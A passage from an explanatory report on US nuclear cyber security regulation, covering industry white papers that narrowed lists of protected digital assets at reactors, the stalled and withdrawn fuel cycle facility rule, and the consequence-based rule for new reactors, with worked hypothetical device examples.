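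The staff then asked whether a licensee could remove all its emergency preparedness assets. William Gross of NEI could not say for certain but thought it possible at a plant where most of the systems were not digital. He said companies would protect the removed assets under their corporate cyber security programmes. § 73.54 does not govern those programmes, though they may be good.

Eric Lee, an NRC cyber security specialist, pointed out that some devices might need more protection under the new method. A device that stayed on the list would be there because an attack on it could actually harm an emergency function, and the NRC expected licensees to protect such a device as direct. Under the existing guidance, the same device could have been indirect, since the tests for that class mainly cover harm to safety and security. The proposal could therefore shorten the list while raising the protection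 of some of the remaining devices.

NEI submitted a revised paper in April 2020. The NRC concluded in its *Response to NEI White Paper* (19 May 2020) that the changes were consistent with approaches it had already approved. It said that the letter was not an endorsement and that it expected future editions of the NEI documents to include the changes. Licensees could adopt them in the meantime, but each had to make sure that doing so did not make its own security plan less effective.

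### Balance of plant: zero megawatts within 15 minutes

The balance-of-plant paper, whose final version Gross submitted on 23 July 2020, would remove some devices from the list and reduce the controls on most of the others.

The old test covered any device that could affect reactivity and cause an unplanned shutdown or disturbance, and it set no minimum size for the disturbance. Under the new test, the shutdown or disturbance must reduce the plant's generated megawatts to zero within 15 minutes. A device that could cut output only by half no longer qualifies on this basis, although it may still be a CDA for another reason.

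Gross took the 15-minute limit from CIP-002-5.1a, a later version of the standards that nuclear plants had left in 2010. That standard covers a digital asset if its loss or misuse would, within 15 minutes, harm equipment that the grid needs for reliable operation. Gross interprets this as a total loss of output for a power station, but the definition as quoted does not mention zero megawatts, and a sudden loss of 500 megawatts might also matter to the grid. Revision 0 of NEI 13-10 had treated a change of 300 megawatts in under 15 minutes as grounds for classifying a device as direct. Six years later, a device that could cause only that change would not be on the list under the balance-of-plant test.

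The threshold is a better safety measure than it may seem, because a disturbance severe enough to trip the reactor quickly will also stop the generator, so the most worrying feedwater and turbine controls remain covered. It works less well for slow attacks. A device that could trip the reactor after 40 minutes would not meet the test, even though the safety systems would have to respond just as they would to a trip after ten. Operators would have longer to intervene, which is a reasonable argument for relaxing the security controls on such a device but a weaker one for removing it from the list.

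For devices still on the list, the paper sets controls according to the plant's importance to the grid:

- a plant is high impact if the grid could lose more than 3,000 megawatts of electricity;
- it is medium impact if the loss could exceed 1,500 megawatts, or if the grid depends on it in certain other ways, such as needing a particular unit to keep running;
- otherwise it is low impact, which Gross expected to be the result for most nuclear plants.

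Medium- and high-impact plants apply all seven baseline criteria to their balance-of-plant CDAs. At a low-impact plant, the assessment normally ends sooner, and the devices rely on site-wide measures such as training, physical protection, incident response and control of portable media. But even a low-impact plant must apply all seven criteria to any device that is outside the protected area (the guarded zone around the plant's vital equipment), is not isolated from other networks, or is connected to assets that are not isolated.

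The paper also deletes the six additional controls for devices that could trip the reactor. It keeps the label "BOP-Scram/Trip" but applies it to devices that are poorly isolated or whose plant is important to the grid, so a feedwater controller that could trip the reactor might not get it.

In a letter of 14 August, the NRC found these changes consistent with § 73.54. It reasoned that the scope of § 73.54(a)(1) was unaffected because balance-of-plant assets that affect reactivity would stay within its oversight. A device can therefore be within the scope of the rule without being a CDA, as paragraph (b)(1) allows. For such a device, the main remaining requirement in practice is the licensee's written assessment, which inspectors may ask to see.

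The NRC extended its rule to the balance of plant in 2010 because it considered the equipment connected to radiological health and safety. Ten years later, the industry proposed deciding which of that equipment to protect, and how well, largely by its effect on the electricity supply. The 2010 decision probably brought in many devices that matter only to the grid, and if so, the change is defensible. It would be hard to justify for a device with a real connection to safety, but the other screening questions are supposed to identify those devices.

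### Safety-related and security assets

NEI revised its paper on safety-related and important-to-safety assets after a public meeting on 10 June 2020. On 28 August, the NRC found the paper's method of identifying and protecting these critical digital assets consistent with NEI 08-09, the industry's template for security plans, but again did not formally endorse the paper. The paper left out balance-of-plant devices that affect reactivity, which the other paper already covered.

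NEI submitted the security paper on 18 December 2020, and the NRC discussed it with the industry on 28 January 2021. Shana Helton, who headed the NRC division responsible for cyber security, replied in March. *Response to NEI White Paper* (Helton, 2021) enclosed staff comments but did not find the proposal consistent with the rule, although the NRC had found the other three consistent. The 2022 edition of NEI 10-04 later provided some relief through its allowance for security support functions.

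The NRC was slower to update its own guide, RG 5.71. In August 2018, it announced a draft of Revision 1 that would include guidance on the balance of plant, nearly eight years after the Commission decided to cover it. The 2022 draft referred to the industry's papers, and the NRC published Revision 1 in 2023. By then, licensees had been free to use the changes in three of the papers for more than two years. Revision 1 therefore did more to bring the NRC's text into line with the screening already in use than to start a new round of removals. The draft Revision 2 of June 2026 concentrates on reducing the number of controls.

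There appears to be no public count of CDAs at plants before and after these changes. Gross predicted a reduction at plants that had read the reactivity test strictly but gave no figures, and neither did the NRC in its replies. The reduction could be large at a plant that had listed every device in the turbine hall and small at one that had listed only devices that could cause big changes in power.

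### Five devices under three sets of guidance

A hypothetical plant with a single 1,000-megawatt reactor shows how the results differ. The grid does not especially depend on the plant. Apart from the telephone exchange, the devices are inside the protected area and isolated from outside networks. The 2010 column reflects the October 2010 decision on the balance of plant.

| Device | 2010 procedure | NEI 13-10 Revision 6 | After the later changes |
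|---|---|---|---|
| Speed controller on an emergency diesel generator | CDA, all controls | Direct, all technical controls | Direct, no change |
| Feedwater controller | CDA, all controls | Balance of plant, seven criteria and six further controls | Stays on the list, site-wide measures only |
| Cooling controller on the main transformer | CDA, all controls | Balance of plant, seven criteria and six further controls | Leaves the list |
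| Emergency telephone exchange with satellite phones as backup | CDA, all controls | Emergency preparedness, four criteria | Leaves the list if nothing else keeps it there |
| Air-conditioning controller for a room of safety electronics | CDA, all controls | Indirect, seven criteria | Indirect, no change |

The diesel generator supplies the safety pumps when the plant loses grid power. An attack on its controller could disable that supply immediately, so the controller remains classed as direct under every later version. The plant can use a ready-made assessment to reduce the paperwork, but this does not lower the standard of protection.

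The feedwater controller could shut the reactor down within minutes. Revision 0 listed digital feedwater controls as direct CDAs, but Revision 6 allows the lighter balance-of-plant treatment if the answers to the other safety questions are all "no". If any answer is "yes", for example because a probabilistic risk assessment has shown that the system matters to public health and safety, the team has to test the controller as a possible indirect CDA. It would probably fail that test, and so be classed as direct, because staff could not detect and offset an attack quickly enough. If the answers are all "no", the controller stays on the list after 2020 because it can take output to zero within 15 minutes, but the six further controls no longer apply and the plant is too small to need the seven baseline criteria.

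Revision 6 requires extra controls for the transformer controller because an attacker could use it to turn off the cooling, which would make the transformer overheat and trip the reactor. If that takes 40 minutes, the controller is not a CDA under the 2020 test, because the loss of output comes 25 minutes after the test's time limit.

The team can take the telephone exchange off the list only if the satellite phones are independent of it, the emergency plan covers their use, and staff would discover a fault in time to switch. The team also has to check what the exchange is connected to. If it shares a network with the security force's radio system, having backup phones is not enough to justify removing it, because an attacker might use the exchange to reach the radios.

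Suppose the electronics could fail four hours after the air conditioning stops, a separate thermometer would raise an alarm within half an hour, and staff could set up portable fans in another hour. The plant would then have two and a half hours to spare, and the air-conditioning controller could be classed as indirect. If staff learned of the problem only on rounds every eight hours, the controller would be direct. It would also be direct if the plant relied on this air conditioning to keep the reactor shut down in an accident, because it would then perform a safety function in the sense the NRC insisted on in 2017. The plant cannot use the portable fans to justify taking the controller off the list, because the later guidance does not extend the treatment of emergency telephones to equipment that supports safety.

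### Harmless devices that lead to important ones

All these classes depend on what would happen if a device stopped working or behaved wrongly, but an attacker may want the device only as a pathway to another system. If the air-conditioning controller in the example shares a network switch with the reactor protection system, malicious code could reach the protection system in seconds, so the four hours the room takes to heat up are irrelevant.

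NEI 13-10 addresses this in a requirement that is easy to overlook. For an indirect CDA, the licensee must show that it can detect and offset a compromise before the compromise harms any direct CDA or any safety or security function. A team that considers only the room temperature will wrongly treat the controller as indirect, however well it documents the analysis. If it also considers the shared switch, it should conclude that the licensee cannot detect and offset a compromise in time, and should treat the controller as direct.

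The baseline criteria give some protection even after such a mistake. They ban wireless links and require isolation for the device and everything connected to it, which makes it hard for someone outside the plant to get in. But they do not separate the connected devices from one another, so an infected laptop or memory stick could still start an attack from the least important one. The plant then depends on its controls over portable equipment and its review of each change for new pathways.

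The NRC staff took up the problem again after NEI submitted a paper on software vulnerabilities in August 2022. NEI wanted licensees to be able to rely on existing protections, such as locked rooms and one-way devices, when deciding whether to fix a flaw. In *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Feedback and Observations Regarding NEI's White Paper*, the staff replied that indirect CDAs are "at times connected to Direct CDAs" and are not exempt from vulnerability screening. Licensees must track whether a new flaw could open a route to a CDA that affects safety or security. The staff would not accept "protected by the data diode" as a reason to skip the analysis, because a capable attacker would almost certainly not rely on a single flaw.

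The NRC staff also noted that licensees must address flaws scoring 7.0 or more on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a ten-point scale of severity, but that the threshold drops to 4.0 for equipment that forms the plant's network defences. The lower threshold makes sense because a modest flaw in a boundary device can expose everything behind it. The staff described their comments as observations and not official agency positions, so the comments are evidence of how the NRC's specialists think but do not bind licensees.

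These safeguards apply to every device on the list, including those with the lightest controls. That is a strong reason to keep a device on the list with lighter controls, rather than remove it, when its connections are in doubt. If the plant takes its telephone exchange off the list and a contractor later connects it to a security network, the plant won't find the new route through its routine screening of CDAs and has to catch it when reviewing the change. At the 2019 meeting, Lee told the industry to keep the technical records for assets that were no longer CDAs, so that inspectors could later examine why they had been removed.

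They may not do so often. Under the inspection procedure in force since January 2026, the NRC normally visits each site for one week every three years and examines three critical systems. Inspectors may leave out balance-of-plant CDAs and devices that are not CDAs, and may limit emergency preparedness and important-to-safety CDAs to 10 percent of the sample. Concentrating on the most dangerous equipment is a sensible use of a short visit, but it makes inspectors least likely to look at devices that a licensee has downgraded or removed.

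## The unfinished cyber security rule for fuel cycle facilities

The NRC gave its cyber security rule for reactors its own section in 2009, partly to make it easier to extend the requirements to other types of facility. In 2015 the Commission told the staff to write a rule for the plants that make reactor fuel. The staff's proposal listed a few harms and would have required protection only for digital assets whose compromise would lead to one of them and for which the plant had no substitute. The proposal reached the Commission in October 2017, while NEI's petition about reactors was still pending, and it has never taken effect.

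### Hazards at a fuel plant

The NRC uses the term "fuel cycle facilities" for plants that make uranium into reactor fuel or treat the leftover material. A conversion plant turns uranium concentrate into uranium hexafluoride, which becomes a gas when gently heated. An enrichment plant typically spins the gas in centrifuges to raise the proportion of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in most reactors. A fabrication plant makes the enriched uranium into ceramic pellets and seals them in metal rods. A deconversion plant turns leftover hexafluoride into a more stable form.

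Fuel cycle facilities have no reactor core that can overheat after shutdown, so a test based on core damage would be useless there. Uranium hexafluoride reacts with moisture in the air to produce hydrogen fluoride, which is corrosive and poisonous, so a ruptured container is largely a chemical danger. Enriched uranium can also start an accidental chain reaction, called a criticality, if too much of it collects in one place. The radiation can kill a nearby worker without having any effect off site.

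Theft is a greater concern at fuel cycle facilities than at reactors. The NRC sorts most fuel plants by how useful their material would be to someone making a weapon. A Category I plant may hold at least a "formula quantity", which is five kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium or two kilograms of plutonium. Category II covers material of moderate strategic significance, and Category III material of low significance, including ordinary reactor fuel. Even a Category III enrichment plant can have secrets to protect, because much centrifuge technology is classified.

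Because of this variety, the staff did not simply apply § 73.54 to fuel plants. In the NRC's *Draft Regulatory Analysis for Proposed Rule* (2017), the staff reasoned that US power reactors use similar types of equipment and can share one set of cyber requirements, but that fuel plants differ too much in their processes and in what an attacker could do to them.

### Orders without instructions

Fuel cycle facilities already had some cyber security duties under security orders the NRC issued in 2002 and 2003. The orders dealt mainly with physical attack, but they also required facilities to evaluate their computer and communication networks and fix vulnerabilities "as necessary". The accompanying guidance concentrated on emergency response and off-site help. Most licensees replied that a cyber attack would have little effect on either and that they would monitor network security. The NRC did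 not inspect what licensees did in response to the orders, and it took no enforcement action.

Since 2007, Category I plants have also had to defend against cyber attack, which the NRC explicitly added that year to the design basis threats for sabotage and for theft of material. But the agency did not specify any measures for doing so. At plants with classified information, the Department of Energy sets cyber requirements for the classified computers. The NRC is responsible for the cameras and door alarms that guard those computers, but it had no cyber requirements for this equipment.

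Safety regulation requires most fuel plants to carry out an integrated safety analysis, which identifies possible accidents and the equipment and procedures the plant relies on to prevent them or limit their effects. The NRC's *Draft Backfit Analysis and Documented Evaluation for Proposed Rule* (2017) points out that this analysis does not have to consider malicious acts. A plant could therefore have studied the failure of an instrument without considering that someone might make it give false readings.

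An NRC working group set up in 2010 reviewed the plants' voluntary measures and found that they mainly protected corporate networks. Some of the networks that controlled industrial processes had weaker protection, even though they contained devices with safety and security functions. A plant that started from the worst possible consequences would probably protect those networks first. The plants also relied heavily on locked doors and had little ability to detect an attack, and their network drawings did not seem to show all the connections between devices.

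### The Commission chooses a rule over an order

The staff took the problem to the Commission on 30 December 2014 in SECY-14-0147, which the NRC has kept from the public because it contains security-related information. The NRC's web page *Cyber-Security Rulemaking for Fuel Cycle Facilities* summarises the staff's four reasons for new requirements: the threat was persistent and growing, attackers had many possible ways in, compromised devices were inherently hard to detect, and the consequences could be serious.

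The paper included a draft security order. According to the NRC's *Draft Environmental Assessment and Finding of No Significant Impact for Proposed Rule* (2017), the order would have required each plant to form a cyber security team, train its staff, control portable media, prepare for incidents and report some of them. The plant would also have had to inventory its digital assets and isolate specific ones.

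On 24 March 2015 the Commission rejected the order and told the staff to go straight to a high-priority rulemaking. It asked for a "disciplined, graded approach" to identifying digital assets and for protection graded by consequence. It also told the staff to consider existing site security, such as access controls, and to avoid harming safety by looking at cyber security in isolation. The Commission suggested giving plants 18 months to comply.

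An order could have taken effect much sooner than a rule, but without public comment, which was a drawback because the proposed requirements were new and the plants varied so much. Choosing to write a rule still worked out badly, because the plants ended up with neither an order nor a rule.

The NRC staff moved quickly at first. They visited four plants between August and October 2015, and in September they published a draft of the regulatory basis, which explains why a rule is needed. The NRC released the final version, *Rulemaking for Cyber Security at Fuel Cycle Facilities* (2016), on 12 April 2016. The notice announcing it, *Cyber Security at Fuel Cycle Facilities* (2016), records nine comment submissions on the draft.

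The finished proposal went to the commissioners on 4 October 2017 as SECY-17-0099. In the covering paper, *Proposed Rule* (McCree, 2017), the NRC's executive director for operations asked permission to publish the proposal for 90 days of public comment. By then the staff had held 12 public meetings, and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, had recommended publication.

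### From a list of harms to a list of devices

The new section, § 73.53, would have required each plant to guard against cyber attacks capable of causing a "consequence of concern". An October 2016 draft of the text, the NRC's *Requirements for cyber security at nuclear fuel cycle facilities*, defines these consequences. Three concern safety and apply to every plant:

- a radiation dose of 25 rem or more to anyone, which is five times the annual limit for US radiation workers;
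- an intake of 30 milligrams or more of soluble uranium by anyone outside the controlled area;
- a chemical exposure that could cause irreversible or other serious, long-lasting harm to anyone's health.

The others depend on what the plant holds. They are the loss or unauthorised disclosure of classified information, radiological sabotage, the theft or unauthorised removal of nuclear material, and the loss of the ability to track that material. The table shows how they would have applied to the eight facilities in the NRC's 2017 analysis.

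| Type of facility | Plants | Harms to guard against |
|---|---|---|
| Category I | Three fabrication plants, one of them unfinished | Safety harms, sabotage, theft, loss of material accounting, loss of classified information |
| Category II | None | Safety harms, unauthorised removal of material, loss of material accounting, loss of classified information |
| Category III with classified information | One enrichment plant | Safety harms, loss of classified information |
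| Category III without classified information | Three fabrication plants | Safety harms |
| Conversion and deconversion | One conversion plant | Safety harms |

The staff also distinguished between "active" and "latent" consequences. A consequence is active if the cyber attack causes the harm directly, for example by making a controller overfill or overheat a container until it bursts. It is latent if the attack disables something that would have prevented the harm, so the harm doesn't occur until there is a second event. For example, switching off an alarm does no immediate damage but may allow a thief to get in.

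With the harms defined, a plant would have decided what to protect in five steps:

1. Establish which consequences of concern apply to this type of plant.
2. Identify the digital assets whose compromise would result in one of them.
3. For each of these assets, look for an alternate means of preventing the harm that is itself protected from cyber attack. If there is none, the asset is a "vital digital asset".
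4. Check whether any system that supports a vital digital asset, such as its power supply, could also lead to the harm if compromised. If so, that system needs protection too.
5. Apply the security controls for the type of consequence involved.

For the last step, the NRC's draft guide *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Fuel Cycle Facilities* (2016) provides one set of controls for all vital digital assets and an additional set for each type of consequence. A device that protects a formula quantity of material at a Category I plant would need more controls than one that protects less dangerous material at a Category II plant.

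Under the method, an alternative could be another digital device that was already protected, or something with no computer in it, such as a physical barrier or a guard. It had to be able to do the same job during a cyber attack. The reactor guidance allowed a similar use of alternatives for emergency preparedness equipment, but the method for fuel plants would also have allowed it for safety and security equipment.

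### A uranium gauge at a fabrication plant

The staff illustrates a latent safety consequence with a digital gauge that monitors and limits the concentration of uranium in a process. Suppose a Category III fabrication plant with no classified information uses such a gauge on a pipe leading to a large tank. If the concentration rises too high, the gauge signals a valve to close.

Only the safety harms apply to this plant. An attacker could alter the gauge so that it always read low. If a fault elsewhere then sent concentrated solution down the pipe, uranium would build up in the tank without warning, and a criticality could follow. A worker beside the tank could easily receive more than 25 rem. The gauge therefore goes on the plant's first list, with a latent consequence.

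The result of the next step depends on what else can keep the solution from entering the tank. The plant can probably count sampling as an alternate means if a technician takes a sample before every transfer, measures it on a laboratory instrument with no network connection, and can stop the transfer. The gauge is then not vital and needs none of the rule's security controls. If the technician only checks the reading on the gauge's own screen, the plant has no alternate means, because the check depends on the same gauge. A second digital gauge counts only if the plant already protects it from cyber attack.

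If the gauge is vital, the team looks at its support systems. A power supply also needs controls if an attacker could use it to distort the readings, because that leads to the harm. If the power supply can only fail, it doesn't need them, because failure closes the valve. The plant then applies the common controls to the gauge, along with those for latent safety and security consequences.

The same gauge might be exempt from the rule at an enrichment plant. The rule exempted classified networks authorised by the Department of Energy, and the NRC observed that most digital safety devices at enrichment plants were on such networks. Many of the vital digital assets there would probably have been cameras, electronic locks and intrusion detectors. In its cost estimates, the agency attributed 75 percent of the enrichment plant's effort to protecting classified information and 25 percent to safety.

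### How well the test would have worked

Under the reactor procedure, a digital gauge with a safety function would be a critical digital asset no matter how many backups it had. The fuel cycle method would have produced a shorter list that was easier to justify, since each vital device would be listed because of a named harm that nothing else protected against. It would also have given plants a reason to add simple, non-digital safeguards.

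Relying on laboratory sampling to take the gauge off the vital list weakens the plant's defence. An attacker can tamper with the gauge more easily, and one careless sample might then be enough for an accident. The draft text would have limited this risk somewhat by requiring the plant to review any change to a device on its first list before making it, whether or not the device was vital, and to audit its alternate means periodically. If the plant later connected the laboratory instrument to its network, someone should have noticed that the gauge needed protecting again.

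Finding the right devices is a harder problem. To keep costs down, the staff assumed that plants would begin with existing documents such as the integrated safety analysis. But that analysis leaves out malicious acts, and the staff noted that many plants had considered only how equipment might fail. A crane controller that stops safely when it breaks may look harmless in such an analysis, so a team working mainly from existing documents could miss it, even though an attacker could use it to drop a container.

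The method also has no separate condition for a device that only gives an attacker a route to something important. Suppose a maintenance computer can reach the gauge. The plant could argue that compromising the computer "would result" in a criticality only if the attacker then did several other things. The controls on the gauge might deal with that connection, but the computer would not clearly be on the list. The staff's analysis adds to the uncertainty because it sometimes refers to assets whose compromise "could", rather than "would", result in harm. Differences of this kind led to years of argument on the reactor side.

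### Costs and objections

The NRC estimated that the average plant would spend about $550,000 to set up its programme and $152,000 a year to run it. For all eight plants, the cost was about $4.4 million at the start and $1.2 million a year. With the agency's own costs, the total over 25 years was $39.7 million, or $21.9 million at a 7 percent discount rate. The estimate left out four other plants that had licences but no schedule for construction or operation.

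These figures are probably low. The staff assumed that a plant would need to write only a short statement for each alternate means and would rely on alternatives it already had. They also expected most members of the cyber security team to be existing employees. The NRC later admitted that its cost estimate for the reactor rule had been too low, largely because plants listed far more devices than it had expected. The fuel cycle method was better designed to prevent that, but nobody had tried it at full scale.

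The benefits were harder to estimate, because the staff had no reliable way to predict how often attacks would happen. The staff dealt with part of this problem by classing the provisions on classified information and the design basis threats as necessary for adequate protection, which meant the NRC did not have to show that they were worth their cost. The safety provisions did need a cost justification, so the staff calculated the losses avoided by preventing a single event and concluded that the benefits outweighed the costs. That conclusion depends heavily on how likely such an event is, so it rests more on a judgement about the threat than on calculation.

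In a letter of 19 October 2016, NEI objected that the rule would impose cyber requirements on plants that did not have to defend against a design basis threat. McCree agreed that no plant outside Category I had to do so, but answered that the 2002 and 2003 orders already required those plants to protect against cyber threats, and that they had since come to depend more on digital technology. The orders did establish a duty, but it was so vague that the new rule would have been a large change in practice.

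NEI also wanted the staff to wait for a decision on its petition to narrow the reactor rule. The staff said they would reconsider the scope of the fuel cycle rule if the petition succeeded, but they did not delay the proposal. NEI also complained about the cost estimates, the staffing of cyber security teams and the work needed to screen devices, so the staff revised their figures and added a simpler screening method to the draft guide. The Advisory Committee wanted the staff to go further and let plants rule out groups of components on general principles, without examining every digital asset.

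Another dispute was over unclassified systems that other federal agencies had already accredited, which industry wanted exempted along with the classified ones. The staff put off a decision until the agencies finished revising their own requirements, so in 2017 some plants could not have known which of their systems the rule would cover.

McCree also told the commissioners that the rule would add NRC cyber requirements for classified information, which a government-wide manual already covered, and that the new requirements might conflict with the manual. McCree pointed out too that the rule would protect workers on the site, whereas NRC security rules normally protect the public. The staff had considered counting only off-site harm, but the rule might then not have covered a criticality, even one that killed someone. Counting on-site harm also matched the existing safety rules for fuel plants,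 so the staff's choice seems right.

The staff's last choice was to require a cyber security team, an approved plan and a process for reviewing changes even at a plant designed so well that it had no vital digital assets. The staff reasoned that a later change could introduce a new weakness. That risk is real, but a company had less incentive to redesign its plant if it would have to keep the programme anyway.

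### The withdrawal of July 2025

The Commission left the proposal undecided for more than seven years. The pending petition may have been one reason to wait, but the NRC denied it in August 2021. In October 2024 the agency's web page still listed the date for a final rule as "TBD Pending Commission Direction".

On 9 July 2025 the Commission's secretary, Carrie Safford, told the staff in a memorandum that the commissioners had approved the staff's request to withdraw SECY-17-0099. She gave no reason for the withdrawal. She asked the staff to recommend how to proceed with the proposed rule as part of their work on two executive orders issued that year. Executive Order 14192 deals with deregulation in general, and Executive Order 14300 requires the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale.

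Withdrawing the paper ended the request to publish that proposal but did not by itself end the rulemaking. The staff's recommendation does not appear to be public, and the NRC does not seem to have issued a notice discontinuing the rule, as it has for others. The NRC dropped a related rule for users of certain other radioactive materials in May 2018 (*Cyber Security for Byproduct Materials Licensees*, 2018). In a notice of 25 February 2026, the NRC (2026) discontinued several security rulemakings, but not the fuel cycle rule.

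The rule was still on the NRC's schedule that month. *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026), current to 2 February, lists it as high priority. The staff estimated that a proposed rule would be ready for signature on 24 May 2027 and published on 24 November 2027, but gave no date for a final rule. These dates may be little more than placeholders, because several unrelated rules on the list have dates within about ten days of them.

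The NRC appears to be in no hurry to finish the rule. Its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* omits the rule and presents every rule it does list, except the annual fee schedule, as deregulatory. A new programme costing fuel plants more than $1 million a year would fit badly with that agenda unless the staff could find savings elsewhere to offset it.

The fuel cycle proposals of June 2026 do not seem to address cyber security. Nuclear News' *NRC to make sweeping changes to fuel cycle regs* (2026) lists faster construction of fuel plants, quicker licensing for pilot fuel lines and a new route for licensing plants that reprocess spent fuel, but no changes on cyber security. The final version is expected on 2 February 2027, according to a timeline from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a think tank that supports advanced reactors.

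In its separate security proposal of the same month, the NRC describes the cyber changes as applying to power reactors. The proposal would still affect fuel plants with classified information, by replacing NRC requirements that duplicate the government-wide rules with references to those rules. In 2017 the staff wanted to add NRC cyber requirements in the same area.

Fuel plants still have the general duties they had when the staff began this work, and they do not have to list their vital digital assets because § 73.53 has not been issued. Some may have protected their control networks well on their own initiative, but the NRC has no specific standard to check them against. This gap could become more important as new plants are built, because they are likely to rely heavily on digital controls. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said in June 2026 that the country was rebuilding its fuel industry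 "at a pace not seen in decades".

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission used some of the staff's work in early text for a cyber security rule for new reactors. The text drew on the agency's experience with fuel cycle facilities and again required protection only where an attack could cause a defined level of harm.

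## The consequence-based alternative for new reactors

The early text for new reactors became § 73.110, which came with Part 53. The NRC published Part 53, a licensing framework, on 30 March 2026 in response to a 2019 law. Earlier applicants used Part 50 or Part 52, which developed around large reactors cooled by ordinary water. Part 53 is open to any reactor technology, and a company with a Part 53 licence can choose § 73.54 or § 73.110 for its cyber security programme.

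### Working back from a release or an intrusion

In the text of eCFR's *Technology-inclusive requirements for protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*, § 73.110(a) requires protection against cyber attacks, up to and including the design basis threat, that could cause either of two consequences:

- harm to the safety, security or emergency preparedness functions that digital assets perform to prevent a release of fission products, if that release would give people off site a dose above the limits in § 53.210;
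- harm to the security functions that digital assets perform and that the plant needs to meet its physical security requirements.

Section 53.210 sets the dose limits that a Part 53 plant must meet for design-basis accidents. The corresponding limits in § 50.34 are 25 rem in any two hours to a person at the edge of the exclusion area, and 25 rem over the whole release at the outer edge of the surrounding low population zone. The licensee controls the exclusion area. The staff's draft for fuel plants also used 25 rem, but it counted doses to workers on the site. An attack that wrecked a reactor and injured its operators would not reach the dose threshold in § 73.110 if the containment held.

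The security consequence has no dose threshold. A camera the plant needs to detect intruders is covered even if no attack on the reactor could harm anyone off site, because intruders might come to steal fuel.

Under § 73.54, a team lists the systems that serve protected functions and then looks for reasons to leave devices out. Under § 73.110(b)(1), the team first works out what a cyber attack could lead to, then lists a device only if it plays a part in one of the two consequences. The guide to this method is the NRC's *Establishing Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (RG 5.96), issued in March 2026. A draft revision, *Establishing Risk-Informed and Technology-Inclusive Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (DG-5103), followed in June.

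| Point of comparison | § 73.54 | § 73.110 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | High assurance | Reasonable assurance |
| Attacks that count | Any within the design basis threat that would harm data, access or operation | Only those that could also cause one of the two consequences |
| Safety equipment | Systems "associated with" safety-related and important-to-safety functions | Digital assets whose function prevents an offsite dose above the limits |
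| Security equipment | Systems associated with security functions | Digital assets needed to meet the physical security requirements |
| Emergency preparedness equipment | Systems associated with these functions, including offsite communications | Same dose test as safety equipment |
| Support systems | Covered if their compromise would harm a protected function | Not named in the rule, but DG-5103 includes them on similar terms |
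| Scoping analysis | Stays with the licensee, open to inspection | Goes into the cyber security plan |

DG-5103 includes emergency preparedness equipment because it helps a plant to recover from a successful attack and limit the effects. This is odd, since a telephone link to the local authorities does not prevent a release. A literal reader of § 73.110(a)(1) could leave out every emergency telephone. Paragraph (d) of the rule gives the NRC some support because it requires licensees to mitigate the effects of attacks. But a guide cannot create a duty that the rule lacks, so a licensee could reasonably dispute whether this equipment belongs in scope.

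The rules also differ on when the NRC sees the scoping analysis. Under § 73.54, the agency may not see the analysis until it inspects a running plant. Section 73.110(e)(2) makes the analysis part of the cyber security plan, which an applicant submits with its licence application. The NRC can therefore challenge an omission before the plant starts. This early review is probably the most useful safeguard in § 73.110, given how much the rule allows a licensee to leave out.

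### A controller that might come off the list

Suppose a gas-cooled reactor has a digital controller for a back-up circulator, a large fan that blows helium through the core to cool it. The designers have classified this back-up cooling as important to safety. Because the controller performs that function, it is a critical digital asset under § 73.54. NEI 13-10 would class it as direct, so it would need the full set of technical controls.

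A team using § 73.110 has to determine whether any misuse of the controller could lead to an offsite dose above the limits. An attacker who stops the circulator may not cause such a dose, because some reactors can lose their decay heat through the vessel wall without damage to the fuel.

An attacker could also run the circulator too fast. DG-5103 describes such an attack on the main cooling loop of a gas-cooled reactor. The attacker makes the steam temperature read low, and the control system speeds up the circulator to compensate. The extra flow cools the fuel, which raises reactivity, and the reactor's power rises even though no one requested an increase. The guide suggests limiting how quickly the circulator can change speed, to give operators time to react, and adding a separate system, such as an automatic trip, to stop the rise.

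The result for the back-up controller depends on which safeguard the plant relies on. If a mechanical limit on the circulator's speed is enough to keep any release within the dose limits, the controller may need no protection under § 73.110. The team would still have to consider any digital tool technicians use to set that limit, because DG-5103 warns that a compromised calibration system could make an analogue safeguard ineffective. If the plant relies on a digital trip system instead, that system needs protection and the controller probably stays on the list in a lower category.

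The example in DG-5103 does not calculate an offsite dose, so the guide is helpful for tracing an attack through a reactor but less helpful for proving that a device can safely be removed from the list of devices that need protection.

### Three levels of analysis

DG-5103 divides the work into three levels. The team can stop once it has shown that no cyber attack could cause either consequence.

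1. **Facility.** The team uses the plant's existing safety and security analyses to look for accidents and intrusions that a cyber attack could cause or make worse. It considers events such as a loss of reactivity control, excess pressure, loss of coolant, fire and damage from a turbine running out of control. If the design cannot prevent the consequence, the company can change the design or go on to the next level.
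2. **Function.** The team asks how an attacker could reach each function through physical access, cables, wireless links or portable media. It assumes that an attacker who gets access succeeds immediately. It then looks for barriers that work without action by staff or a digital system, such as a ban on wireless equipment or a data diode.
3. **System.** For any routes still open, the team identifies the systems involved, sets out possible attacks step by step and chooses security controls to stop them.

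At the function level, the gas-cooled example follows an attacker who exploits a small helium leak. The reactor trip controller is in a locked compartment, has no wireless link and sits behind a data diode, so the team can remove it from the attack sequence. The forced cooling system can't use a diode because it needs two-way communication with its operators, so it goes on to analysis at the system level. DG-5103 also calls for analysis at both levels where a plant's network must support remote operation, autonomous operation or artificial intelligence.

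At the system level, a licensee may grade systems as most critical, least critical or noncritical. The most critical systems need every control required to close off all attack routes. The least critical need a selection of controls, which must include some for detecting and delaying an attacker. Controls are optional for noncritical systems. If the plant can perform a critical function by other means, the licensee may downgrade the system that performs it to least critical. The licensee may downgrade an emergency preparedness system to noncritical if it has an independent back-up described in the emergency plan or its procedures.

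This method is better than the draft for fuel plants at handling devices that are harmless in themselves but give an attacker a way to reach important ones. DG-5103 gives the example of a computer that scans portable media for malware before staff load the software on them into critical equipment. The scanner performs no safety function, but the guide counts it as critical because an attacker could use it to harm such a function. To exclude a device, a licensee must show that it neither performs nor supports a critical function and could not harm one, does not need to share a network zone with a critical system, and gives an attacker no route to such a system.

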